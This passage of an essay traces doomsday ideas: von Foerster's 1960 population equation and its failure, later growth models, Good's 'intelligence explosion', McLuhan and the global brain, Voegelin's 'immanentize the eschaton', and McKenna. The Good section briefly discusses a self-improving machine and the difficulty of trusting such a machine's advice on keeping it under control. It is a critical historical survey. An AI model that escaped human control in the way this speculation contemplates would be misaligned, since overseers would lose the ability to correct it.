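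Von Foerster and his students thought this might be wrong for people. Creatures that cannot communicate are stuck in a game in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and if the coalitions keep growing, the whole population ends up playing as one person against nature. Additional members then make the coalition stronger. The authors pointed to the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs that humanity was going this way, and they assumed that *a* rises with numbers:

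*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

Here *a*₀ and *k* are constants to find from data. Putting this into the first equation gives

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

The power of *N* is greater than 1, so the solution is hyperbolic. To see it, divide both sides by *N*^(1 + 1/*k*) and integrate, which gives

*N*^(−1/*k*) = (*a*₀/*k*)(*t*₀ − *t*)

where *t*₀ is the date at which the right-hand side reaches zero and *N* therefore becomes infinite. Writing τ for the time left, *t*₀ − *t*, and collecting the other constants into *K*, the result is

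*N* = *K*/τ^*k*

The authors named *t*₀ "doomsday" and τ "dooms-time".

Teilhard had argued from much the same premise, that humanity becomes more capable as it grows and becomes better connected, but he never turned it into an equation, and the paper does not cite him. The paper uses theological language as a running joke. Besides the paradise, it mentions a "hypothetical Adam", whom the formula places about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. The footnote cites verses from Genesis for people who welcome population growth because it will supply more "devoted souls". The paper describes no judgement, although that is what "doom" meant in older English.

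### The fit

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to copy another. They chose the three constants that brought the curve closest to the estimates:

- *t*₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹
- *k* = 0.990, give or take 0.009

Estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Because *k* is so close to 1, the formula is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left.

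Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately people in the past could have predicted doomsday with the same method: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years and reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last data point. That figure is correct if one counts from the year 1, but it is misleading because the curve climbs from under 3 billion to infinity within that 4 percent.

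The early data were also less reliable than the 7 percent figure implies. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, whereas modern estimates run from about 170 million to 300 million. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Tiroler Tageszeitung, in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, that the model agrees exceptionally well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. Those 350 years of faster-than-exponential growth still need explaining.

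A hyperbolic population has no fixed doubling time. To double *N*, the time left must shrink from τ to τ divided by 2^(1/*k*), so the wait is

τ(1 − 2^(−1/*k*))

With *k* at 0.990, the doubling time is about 0.50τ, or half the time remaining. The paper appears to print 0.445τ, which does not follow from its equation and is probably a slip. In 1960, with almost 67 years to go, the population should have needed about 34 years to double, and in 1993 it should have needed 17.

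The formula can now be compared with what happened. The actual figures below are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Years left | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 36.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 16.9 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 2.9 | 63 | 8.2 |

Almost all the crowding would happen at the very end. The formula gives about 62 trillion people one day before doomsday, each with about two square metres of land. One hour before doomsday, each person would have about a tenth of a square metre.

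### "Squeezed to death"

The paper mocked both sides in the population debate. Pessimists expected growing numbers to run out of food, as Thomas Malthus had warned in 1798, and optimists trusted technology to keep up. The paper sided with the optimists about food, because the growth curve had continued almost unchanged through several technological revolutions, and it concluded that nothing would stop the growth. It predicted that the great-great-grandchildren of people then alive would have enough to eat but would be "squeezed to death".

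The proposed remedy was a "peoplo-stat", which would keep the population steady as a thermostat does temperature. A steady population requires births to match deaths, and since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the control had to work on births. The authors estimated that the birth rate had to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed some proposals, including legislation and heavy taxes on large families, and also mentioned space travel, provided the travellers were not permitted to return. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster, a father of three, did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the prediction to get attention.

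The subtitle of the paper says the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for the last two millennia. Von Foerster titled his 1962 reply to critics "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", and that distinction separates him from William Miller, who believed that God had fixed the date of the end and that nobody could change it. Von Foerster named a day to persuade people to prevent the end, so despite the exact date he is closer to the older prophets, for whom the outcome depended on what people did.

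Few demographers liked the work. *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, and some of the writers called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". One objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The true limit is longer, since at most half the population can be pregnant. This rules out an infinite population, but it does little to undermine the formula's predictions for earlier dates. The formula's doubling time falls to nine months only in the spring of 2025, when there would already be about 120 billion people.

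Harold Dorn, a public health expert, predicted in *Science* in 1962 that the 1960 forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the remark from a news story in the same journal. The forecast did prove unreliable, but not as quickly as Dorn predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

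Von Foerster's intentions remained unclear. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through his archive, points out that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. An early draft had people "choke" to death, a less funny wording than the published one. When *Science* sent him a joke letter that it planned to print, von Foerster took it seriously and wrote a withering reply, learning the truth only at the last minute.

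The archive also contains a serious letter from a housewife in Nova Scotia who was unwillingly pregnant in middle age. She told him that if women could decide how many children to have, there would soon be no population problem. He answered that he agreed with everything she said. MacEachern suggests that he may really have been betting on this, and finds no sign in his writings that he wanted coercion. That reading is a little generous given the taxes and legislation in the paper, although they are presented there as other people's suggestions.

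Others used the equation to support their own causes. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that a chemical industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that pesticides would be needed to feed the predicted population. In 1971 the equation was cited in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court as evidence that the government had no good reason to favour more births.

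### Why the curve broke

The paper makes a second prediction, which failed earlier and tells us more. Since *a* = *k*/τ, the yearly growth rate should always be about 99 percent divided by the number of years left. For 1963 that is 1.5 percent. The actual rate peaked that year at about 2.3 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The population was growing faster than the formula required, which is why it was still ahead of schedule in 1987. But the required rate kept rising, to 2.9 percent by 1993, while the actual rate fell. MacEachern, in an article published by SciTechDaily as *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says the population fell behind around 1993. By United Nations figures, this happened a year or two later.

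The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. By 2026 the world's birth rate was slightly under half its 1960 level, roughly the cut that the peoplo-stat required. The fall came from contraception, schooling for girls, city life, lower child mortality and, in China and for a time in India, compulsion, rather than from a single control mechanism. Von Foerster had assumed that better living conditions would always mean more surviving children. This had been broadly true for most of history, when people on the edge of subsistence had larger families in good times, but richer people in the twentieth century mostly chose smaller ones.

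In an October 2026 commentary in *Science*, which Slashdot also quotes, the economist Javier Birchenall called the equation a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". He thought the mistake lay in treating a temporary pattern as a universal law, not in the mathematics.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The date was partly a joke. The calculation gave 2026.87, which falls in about the middle of November. *The New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked around the centre of the range and found a convenient Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the science did not support such precision at all, because of the margin of five and a half years. Taken literally, that margin runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of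 2032, so the predicted period has not yet ended, though by 2026 the population was tens of billions below the equation's figure.

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a two-day meeting that ended on 13 November 2026, the date von Foerster's 1960 paper had given for doomsday. The announcement, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, promised discussion of singularities, of doomsdays in religion and popular culture, and of the need to move doomsday from time to time. It also said that the organisers wanted to make the public aware of the approaching peak in world population, a concern about what happens when growth stops.

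Speakers in Vienna also discussed artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and antibiotic resistance. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk, worried less about runaway machines than about AI's power to worsen surveillance and inequality. Participants talked about warnings that had helped to prevent what they warned of, such as those about acid rain and the ozone layer. There is no good evidence that von Foerster's paper did the same by changing how many children people had, though it did get attention.

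### Growth models after von Foerster

In a 1993 paper on population and technology since one million B.C., the economist Michael Kremer gave the equation a firmer basis by replacing coalitions with inventions. Any number of people can use the same idea, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology at twice the rate. If the population also grows until incomes fall back to subsistence, better technology leads to more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to 1.

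Kremer tested the theory that more people produce more ideas by comparing places that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. From largest to smallest, these were the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa, then the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If the theory was right, the larger places should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reached the others, and they did. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The test covers only five places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it does not depend on fitting a curve. Kremer also removed the doomsday by assuming that people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

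In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson described economic growth that accelerates without ever becoming infinite. He found that total world production fits a series of exponential stages (hunting, farming and industry), each growing about a hundred times as fast as the last. With only three stages as evidence, he thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that another might begin within the next century, with an economy that doubles in days rather than years.

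David Roodman went back to the hyperbola in 2020 but added random shocks. He fitted his model to estimates of world production over twelve thousand years, and in the median case it reaches infinity in about 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady recent growth suggests, not as a forecast of infinite output. He also showed that adding natural resources to the model could turn the explosion into a collapse. Recent growth has been slower than his equation predicts, much as population growth was after the 1970s.

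An essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which SSC Podcast (2019) broadcast with the label "very speculative", gives a reason to still take such curves seriously. It argues that more wealth used to lead to more people, who had more ideas, which created more wealth. This loop broke around 1960, when greater wealth stopped leading to population growth. If machines could do research, money could buy researchers directly, and the loop would start again.

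### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good had proposed a shorter version of that loop, without population, in 1965. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war. His paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" is mostly about how memory and meaning might work in a brain or a computer, but readers remember it for one paragraph near the beginning.

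Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person. Good concludes that it could design machines better than itself. That conclusion would follow easily if one person had built the machine, because a much better designer should be able to improve on that person's best work. But thousands of people design computers together and draw on decades of earlier work. A machine could outdo each of them and still not match the whole group, although the difference shrinks if its owners can run many copies.

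Good then argues that the better machine would design a still better one, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because Walsh's self-improving machine, which never exceeds twice its original intelligence, is consistent with everything in the argument up to this point. An explosion also requires that improvements not become harder faster than the machines become smarter, and Good gives no equation or evidence for this. However, his argument needs only enough rounds of improvement to leave people well behind, not infinite intelligence.

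Good's argument differs in kind from Adams's and von Foerster's. They extended past trends, so their forecasts depended on the assumption that those trends would continue. Good described a process that had not yet started, so trends in coal or population can neither confirm nor refute his argument, and it gives no date. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but that was a judgement about engineering, and it was wrong. He was more accurate about the method, since he expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network.

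Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is peculiar because people would have to trust the machine's advice about controlling it before they knew it was under control. Good did not say how to make a machine docile or how likely it was to be docile.

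Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In autobiographical notes from 1998, he quoted it and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

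## The worldwide network as a mind, 1960s–1990s

Good expected a single machine to overtake people. Other writers of the 1960s thought radio, television and telephones were already changing the human condition by linking people together, whether or not anyone ever built an ultraintelligent machine. They took much of this idea from Teilhard's noosphere. But the version that reached internet enthusiasts in the 1990s was largely the work of Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980), a Canadian professor of English who became the best-known media theorist of his time.

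### McLuhan's nervous system

McLuhan held that every tool extends part of the body, as a wheel extends the foot, and that electric media extend the central nervous system, so that people everywhere feel events at the same moment. He had become a Catholic in 1937 and went to mass every day. According to Krüger's *Gaia, God, and the Internet* (2015), he probably learned about Teilhard from Walter Ong, a Jesuit and former student of his. Ong lodged in the same house as Teilhard in Paris in the early 1950s and read the manuscript of *The Phenomenon of Man* there. His 1952 review of McLuhan's first book included an account of the noosphere, in which the whole world heard every day what was going on in Washington, Paris and, "with reservations", Moscow.

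McLuhan was at first openly grateful to Teilhard. In *The Humanities in the Electronic Age*, McLuhan (1961) wrote that Teilhard would always have the credit for having "correctly defined the major change of our age". In a letter, McLuhan (1963) called the extension of the nervous system by electromagnetism a "persistent theme" of *The Phenomenon of Man*. That is an exaggeration, since communication was never Teilhard's main subject, and Krüger finds only two short remarks about media in Teilhard's work. Krüger's count seems a little low, because *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, an essay Teilhard wrote just after the Second World War, also mentions "a generalized nervous system" covering the globe.

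In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), McLuhan explained the noosphere as "a technological brain for the world". Krüger shows that McLuhan had replaced Teilhard's noosphere, which consisted of thought and was as old as humanity, with one that consisted of equipment and had begun with electricity. McLuhan also introduced Teilhard as "a very Romantic biologist" and left out his priesthood, Christ and the Omega Point, leaving readers with a transformation of the species that they could observe through television.

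The villagers in McLuhan's "global village" know each other's business but do not necessarily agree, although people often treat the phrase as another name for the noosphere. Krüger traces the phrase to the painter and novelist Wyndham Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that the earth had become "one big village, with telephones laid from one end to the other". McLuhan, who called his 1968 book *War and Peace in the Global Village*, thought that electric media were returning people to the condition of a tribe without writing, and that terror was normal in such a tribe because everything affects everything else all the time.

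McLuhan was more hopeful about computers. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he expected them to translate any language into any other instantly, which promised "a Pentecostal condition of universal understanding and unity". In the Acts of the Apostles, the Holy Spirit enables foreigners in Jerusalem at Pentecost to hear the apostles each in their own language, and Peter tells the crowd that a prophet had promised such things for the last days. McLuhan gave the Spirit's role to the computer. He suggested that the next step would be to replace languages with a general consciousness, which might bring lasting peace.

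McLuhan repeated the idea in his *Playboy* interview (1969). He agreed that he was talking about global telepathy, and he imagined a world consciousness linked to a world computer. When the interviewer asked whether this was more mystical than technological, McLuhan said yes, but added that mysticism is "just tomorrow's science dreamed today".

### An imitation of the Church

In the same interview, McLuhan said he viewed the upheavals he described with "total personal dislike and dissatisfaction". Near the end, in a passage reprinted in McLuhan's New Sciences' *Yeats' rough beast slouching toward Bethlehem* (2024), he said electric media "could conceivably usher in the millennium" but might also produce the Anti-Christ. The rough beast comes from W. B. Yeats's poem "The Second Coming", in which a monster arrives where readers expect Christ. The Center for Christogenesis, which promotes Teilhard's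 thought, nevertheless presents McLuhan as a prophetic thinker who understood Teilhard's vision and quotes this interview at length.

Two months later, McLuhan was harsher in a private letter to the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, which Krüger quotes. He complained that electric media encourage the illusion that the world is a spiritual substance, and called the result "a reasonable facsimile of the mystical body, a blatant manifestation of the Anti-Christ". The mystical body is the Church, understood as people joined to Christ and through him to one another. In Christian tradition the Antichrist deceives people by imitating Christ, so for McLuhan the danger was that a wired world resembled a united Church. He added that the Prince of this World, meaning the devil, is "a very great electric engineer". Yet in the same letter McLuhan (1969) still held that evolution had "shifted from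 biology to technology" since electricity. He still accepted much of Teilhard's description of what was happening but no longer shared his hope about it.

How much McLuhan owed to Teilhard is disputed. His son Eric told Krüger in 2006 that McLuhan had found nothing in Teilhard that he thought he could use, which is hard to reconcile with the tributes of 1961 and 1963. The journalist Tom Wolfe, in remarks quoted by the Theopolis Institute, suggested that McLuhan kept quiet about Teilhard in public partly because people doubted Teilhard's orthodoxy. The dates fit this explanation fairly well, since McLuhan named Teilhard in *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, published in the year of Rome's warning, but not in *Understanding Media* two years later.

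### From ten billion people to the Web

Some writers had imagined a shared brain as a better library. The Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet wrote in 1935 that people would not need documents if they could merge with a being as omniscient as God. Failing that, he proposed a machine that would record everything and show it on a screen to anyone in an armchair. H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which he called the "world brain" and expected to dissolve human conflict. Heylighen describes both proposals in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012) and credits the phrase "global brain" to Peter Russell, a physicist interested in Eastern religions.

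In *The Awakening Earth* (1982), Russell compared society to an organism and recommended meditation to bring its members into deeper harmony. He also argued that a system with about ten billion parts, in close enough communication, tends to jump to a higher level of organisation. By his figures, a brain had ten billion neurons, and the earth would soon have almost ten billion people. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later applied this argument to the internet.

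Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and points out that the brain has more like 100 billion neurons, far above any current forecast of world population. The argument would fail even with the right number, because how the parts connect evidently matters more than how many there are. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious.

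Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg's *A Globe, Clothing Itself with a Brain*, published in *Wired* in June 1995, presented Teilhard as an obscure priest who had supplied the philosophy for "planetary, Net-based consciousness" fifty years earlier. In her later book *Cybergrace*, she wrote that the divine expresses itself through communication networks, but she avoided Teilhard's teaching about Christ. Mark Pesce, who had developed a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the Web, removed the theology altogether. He combined the noosphere with James Lovelock's Gaia theory, which treats the earth as a single living thing. Pesce admitted that nobody could be sure the Web was the noosphere, but said that "it feels that way".

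Krüger's main finding is that these writers inherited McLuhan's version of the noosphere rather than Teilhard's, and then moved its beginning again, from the electric age to the internet. Teilhard thought the process spanned all of human existence, but these writers started it with software from the early 1990s. Krüger also draws on a history by Randy Connolly that gives reason for caution about the internet. People expected the canals of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to unite all nations and abolish war, and later expected much the same of the telegraph, railways, radio and television.

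### Heylighen's working model

In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read explained how an intelligent network would learn or think. He and his student Johan Bollen set out a mechanism in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996).

Heylighen and Bollen began with Hebb's rule from neuroscience, that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are often active together. On the Web of 1996, a link existed only if an author had put it there, and the software had no record of how useful it was. They proposed to give every link a strength that would rise when people followed it and fall when they rarely did. If many people went from page A to page B and then to page C, the software would also create a weak link from A straight to C and another from B back to A. It would show users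 only the links that became strong enough. Each step would use information about pages at most two links away. But once A linked to C, people who continued to D would make a link from A to D possible, so over time the method could connect pages that began far apart.

They tried this on a small web of randomly linked words. As people chose links, the web became a network of words with related meanings. The experiment showed that the rule can collect associations people already have, which is useful but well short of thinking.

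They relied on "spreading activation" for thinking. In their example, a worried owner whose dog keeps licking a mirror enters "dog", "licking" and "mirror". Each word gets a starting value, which passes along its links and is multiplied by the strength of each link. Values that reach the same page are added together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dog" and "mirror" start at 1 and link to "animal" and "glass" with a strength of 0.5. If "animal" and "glass" both link to an article about animals that touch glass with a strength of 0.4, the article receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from each side and scores 0.4. A page connected to only one side would score 0.2. The owner therefore finds the article even if it doesn't contain the words "dog" and "mirror".

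Small programs called agents would run these searches across the Web, copying themselves wherever the path forked, with a cut-off to stop them from multiplying like viruses. Heylighen and Bollen expected the network eventually to derive rules that nobody had entered, for example that licking mirrors is a symptom of some nervous disease. If people had brain implants, a thought might then pass from one person to the Web, to someone else, and back.

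### What the links leave out

Hebb's rule works less well with people than with neurons. People follow a link more often when the software displays it, so a link that gains an early lead can keep it just by being displayed. A false page can also be as popular as a true one. And unlike neurons, people can benefit from making a link popular, so a merchant can pay for clicks.

Heylighen saw a related problem in free riders, who benefit from a group without contributing. With the social scientist Donald Campbell, he argued that the majority in a closely connected group presses everyone to follow its rules, and that groups with cooperative rules outcompete the others. This pressure to conform would restrain cheats, but also anyone with an unpopular but correct idea. Competition between groups also cannot improve a group that includes the whole world, because it has no rivals.

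Even if all this worked, the result would be only an excellent memory with a search engine. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who called society an organism, still denied that it had a mind of its own, because consciousness is concentrated in one small part of an animal but spread among all the members of a society. Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, discusses more recent theories of consciousness. According to one, a conscious brain can be in a great many different states, each of which is a tightly integrated state of the whole. According to another, the brain has a "global workspace" that makes one item at a time available to all its specialised parts, and Vidal asks what could play that role in the noosphere.

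News of a war or a World Cup final comes closest to a shared workspace, since billions of people attend to it at once, but they decide separately and nothing then acts for all of them. A chatbot is further from one because, although a single model may serve hundreds of millions of people, it deals with them in separate conversations. A mind also has aims. Heylighen and Bollen conceded that sharing knowledge is easier than merging the goals and values of everyone on the Web, and they declined to predict whether such a merger would happen. The novelist Vernor Vinge thought that a large enough network might "wake up", but faster links alone would not give it a workspace or aims.

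Teilhard also called for love, because he thought pressure could not unite people without it. In *How May We Conceive and Hope that Human Unanimization will be Realized*, from January 1950, he observed that the two greatest scientists in the world might work on the same problem and still detest each other. He had noticed after the war that people seemed to hate one another more than ever just when everything was driving them closer.

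Teilhard thought people needed two kinds of sympathy, a love of the movement that was carrying them all along and a care for what is "most unique and incommunicable" in one another. Recommendation software relies on nearly the opposite of the second, because it predicts what a person will like from the choices of similar people. Teilhard also thought the centre that united people had to be personal, so the internet could not be that centre, even if people came together there.

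### The forecasts in 2026

Nobody can check whether the internet is becoming conscious without first saying what would count as evidence. Other predictions about the internet were more definite, and more than a billion people now use AI systems through it.

Heylighen and Bollen predicted that people would be able to find the answer to practically any question that somebody had already answered, even if they asked it vaguely. That is now close to true, and the dog's owner can describe the problem in ordinary words. AI systems also discover new things, including mathematical proofs. But these systems use models that developers train on an enormous collection of text. Training changes connections inside the model rather than between public web pages, and the model usually runs in a company's data centre. In 2012 Heylighen could still describe the global brain as a system that no individual or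 organisation controlled. That description fits less well now that a few companies run the leading models. Thoughts do not yet flow between brains and the Web either, as only a small number of patients have implants that turn brain signals into text or speech.

McLuhan was right about translation, which is now nearly instant between the major languages. Universal understanding has not followed, and perhaps he should not have expected it, since people who share a language have fought many civil wars. His global village also took a long time to include most of the world. Krüger recalls that in 2000 Kofi Annan, then head of the United Nations, pointed out that most people had never made a telephone call. By 2025 about three-quarters of the world's people were using the internet, but some two billion were not.

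The most exact forecast has also failed most clearly. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, treated the internet and the noosphere as the same thing and calculated that the internet would consume all the world's electricity by about 2062. He assumed that it was using the output of thirty nuclear power stations, or 2 percent of the total, and that the information stored on it doubled every two years. Yet his results, 990 power stations in 2045 and 1,500 in 2062, match a steady increase of thirty stations a year from thirty in 2013. If electricity use had doubled every two years, it would have reached 100 percent in about 2024. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent that year. AI is pushing the share up, but engineers have so far kept increasing the amount of information they can store and process with each unit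 of power.

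## How the word "eschaton" left theology, 1952–2003

In 1950 "eschaton" was a technical term among biblical scholars, and few other English speakers used it. Dodd had applied it to a climax that he believed had already come. Over the next half-century, a political philosopher used the word for the goal of history, conservatives wore it on badges, a lecturer on psychedelic drugs predicted a date for the eschaton, and a science-fiction novelist used the word as a machine's name.

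### Voegelin and Joachim of Fiore

Eric Voegelin (1901–1985) was a German-born political philosopher who fled Austria after the Nazi takeover of 1938. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), he argued that modern political movements had moved the Christian hope of salvation into history.

His standard of comparison was Augustine, who distinguished sacred history, which leads to Christ, the Church and a fulfilment beyond the world, from the history of states, which has no such direction. Empires rise and fall in an ageing world until the end comes.

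Joachim of Fiore (died 1202), an abbot in Calabria, gave up this separation. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Eric Voegelin on Understand the Gnosticism Behind the Modern Political Movements*, Voegelin explains how Joachim matched history to the Trinity. The age of the Father belonged to the layman and had Abraham as its leader. The age of the Son began with Christ and belonged to the priest. An age of the Spirit would belong to the monk, and its leader would appear by 1260, counting forty-two generations of thirty years after Christ. People would then receive the Spirit's gifts directly and no longer need the Church or its sacraments. Joachim still expected the last judgement, but he placed a time of fulfilment on earth before it.

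Voegelin saw copies of this scheme throughout modern thought. Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, divided history into theological, metaphysical and scientific phases, and Marx divided it into primitive communism, class society and final communism. Voegelin also counted the Nazis' Third Reich as a copy. Joachim, however, still expected the Spirit to enter history from outside. People began to expect history to reach its fulfilment without outside intervention only in the eighteenth century, with the idea of progress, and Voegelin reserved the word "secularization" for that second step.

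Voegelin thought that expecting a fulfilment within history rested on a fallacy. To know what history is for, a person would have to know all of it, which is impossible because it "extends into the unknown future". Christians may believe in a fulfilment because they place it beyond the world and hold it on faith. Anyone who expects it within history has treated "a symbol of faith as if it were a proposition" about something people can observe. Voegelin called this the "fallacious immanentization of the Christian eschaton". He thought it appealed to people because faith is uncomfortable, since "uncertainty is the very essence of Christianity" and many people would rather be certain.

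Voegelin's argument works well against Teilhard's cone, because Teilhard knew about its apex only by assuming the shape. It does not apply to von Foerster's doomsday. An equation that reaches infinity in 2026 implies nothing about the purpose of history, and a census can refute it. Voegelin used the word "eschaton", but he showed only that nobody can know history's telos, in the sense of a purpose achieved.

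Voegelin thought the movements that borrowed the Christian goal lost the idea of grace, because people now had to save themselves. They kept the idea of judgement, but in an ugly form. Comte promised those who contributed to civilisation a kind of immortality in the memory of mankind, much like the one the Marxists offered Teilhard, which he refused. Everyone else would be forgotten, and Voegelin thought the secret police of his own time had put that idea into practice.

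He called all these believers Gnostics, which is the weakest part of the book. The ancient Gnostics generally thought the material world was bad and that secret knowledge could free the soul from it, which is nearly the opposite of expecting to perfect the world. Riedl argues that Joachim shows how badly the label fits, and that Voegelin increasingly saw the problem and offered a better version of his thesis in 1974. Public Discourse's *Don't Immanentize the Eschaton!* (2025) doubts that Joachim had much influence on later political thinkers, and Voegelin did not establish that he did. Dyzenhaus, in *'Immanentizing the Eschaton'*, describes a 1950s debate between Voegelin and his former doctoral supervisor, the jurist Hans Kelsen, who denied that modern political theories were disguised religions. The philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg disagreed over much the same question.

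### The slogan

Voegelin's ideas reached a large public quickly. Time's *Journalism and Joachim's Children* (1953), an essay for the magazine's thirtieth birthday, summarised his book and applied it to the Korean War, the United Nations and Senator McCarthy. Writers at *National Review*, the conservative magazine William F. Buckley founded in 1955, then took up "Gnosticism" as a name for what they thought was wrong with liberals. The Bulwark's *The Origins of Conservatism's 'Gnostic' Meme* describes a rally of 18,000 young conservatives in New York in 1962, where Brent Bozell attacked the belief that salvation "can be accomplished on this earth". Barry Goldwater, the main speaker, disliked this so much that he threatened to walk out unless Bozell left the stage.

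Voegelin's 1952 book does not contain the exact phrase "immanentize the eschaton". The earliest known printed example seems to be in Buckley's *The Unmaking of a Mayor* (1966), about his failed campaign for mayor of New York. Buckley writes that politics should not "attempt to immanentize the eschaton" and credits the "lofty phrase" to Voegelin (quoted in Blosser 2009). Members of Young Americans for Freedom, a group Buckley had helped to found, wore badges with the words "Don't let them immanentize the eschaton". Pauling (2021), in *Revisiting Eric Voegelin*, dates the badges only to the 1960s, so some may be older than Buckley's book.

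The slogan was partly a joke about long words, but it also changed the meaning of "eschaton." *Don't Immanentize the Eschaton*, a theologian's article in the National Catholic Register, defines the eschaton as the end of the world, with the Second Coming and the General Judgment, which politics could neither bring about nor stop. On the badge, the word meant a perfect society that liberals were trying to build, without Christ's return or judgment, though many wearers presumably believed in both. The slogan was also vague enough to use against almost any reform, a fault that The Bulwark finds in Voegelin's definition of Gnosticism.

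Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson, both former *Playboy* editors, used the joke in *Illuminatus!* (1975), a comic novel in three volumes. It opens with the sentence "It was the year when they finally immanentized the Eschaton." "They" are the Illuminati, a secret society whose leaders plan to slaughter the crowd at a Bavarian rock festival and use the energy released by the deaths to live forever. Conservatives had warned that liberals would wreck society by trying to perfect it, and Shea and Wilson turned that warning into a literal plot. Their eschaton is still a final event that leads to eternal life, but it is brought about by murder and only a few people benefit.

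Wilson also helped Terence McKenna, the next user of the word, to find readers. Wilson's *Cosmic Trigger* (1977) described McKenna's theory of time. According to Meyer's *History of the Timewave Zero Software* (1999), the first European known to have studied the theory came across it in that book.

### McKenna's object at the end of time

Terence McKenna (1946–2000) was an American writer and lecturer who recommended psychedelic mushrooms as a source of knowledge. In 1971 he took them with his brother Dennis at La Chorrera, in the Colombian Amazon, and came away convinced that he had received a map of time. His biographer St John reports in *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism* (2023) that he first called the map "the Eschaton" and later "the Timewave". McKenna grew up Catholic, so he may have learned the word from the Church rather than from Voegelin or Buckley. It is not clear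 when he first used it in print. He says "History is the shock wave of the Eschaton" on a 1992 record by the British band The Shamen.

McKenna thought the universe produces and preserves "novelty", by which he meant new and denser connections. Stars made carbon, carbon made chemistry possible, and life, animals and culture followed. He expected people and machines to merge next. Each level supports the one above it, so each arrives faster. By his estimate, twenty years now bring as much novelty as a billion years did five billion years ago. At the limit, every point in the universe would be in contact with every other. An opposing tendency, which he called habit, repeats what already exists and sometimes gains ground for a while.

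McKenna also thought that an attractor at the end of time was causing all this. In mathematics, an attractor is a state towards which a system settles, as a swinging pendulum settles to rest. The pendulum moves because of forces acting on it now, whereas McKenna thought his attractor pulled from the future. He called it the "transcendental object at the end of time" and believed that it throws reflections of itself back into the past, where prophets and artists catch them.

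Much of this is Teilhard's Omega, and McKenna admitted the influence. He suggested that he hadn't mentioned Teilhard partly because his mother had been keen on him. When asked how they differed, McKenna said of Teilhard, "he's me without drugs or immediacy." Teilhard placed the end several million years away, while McKenna expected it within a normal lifetime.

McKenna kept more of the word's theological meaning than the conservatives had, because his eschaton is a goal as well as an end, and he imagined everyone who had ever lived gathered around it. He left out judgement and replaced grace with chance, since he thought a Christ or a Buddha was just "dumb lucky" to be struck by one of the reflections. He was vague about God, though he liked the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's idea of a god that grows towards itself through time. St John finds grief behind the scheme, whose first version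 was a wave of sixty-four days that began on the day McKenna's mother died.

### A map of time from the *I Ching*

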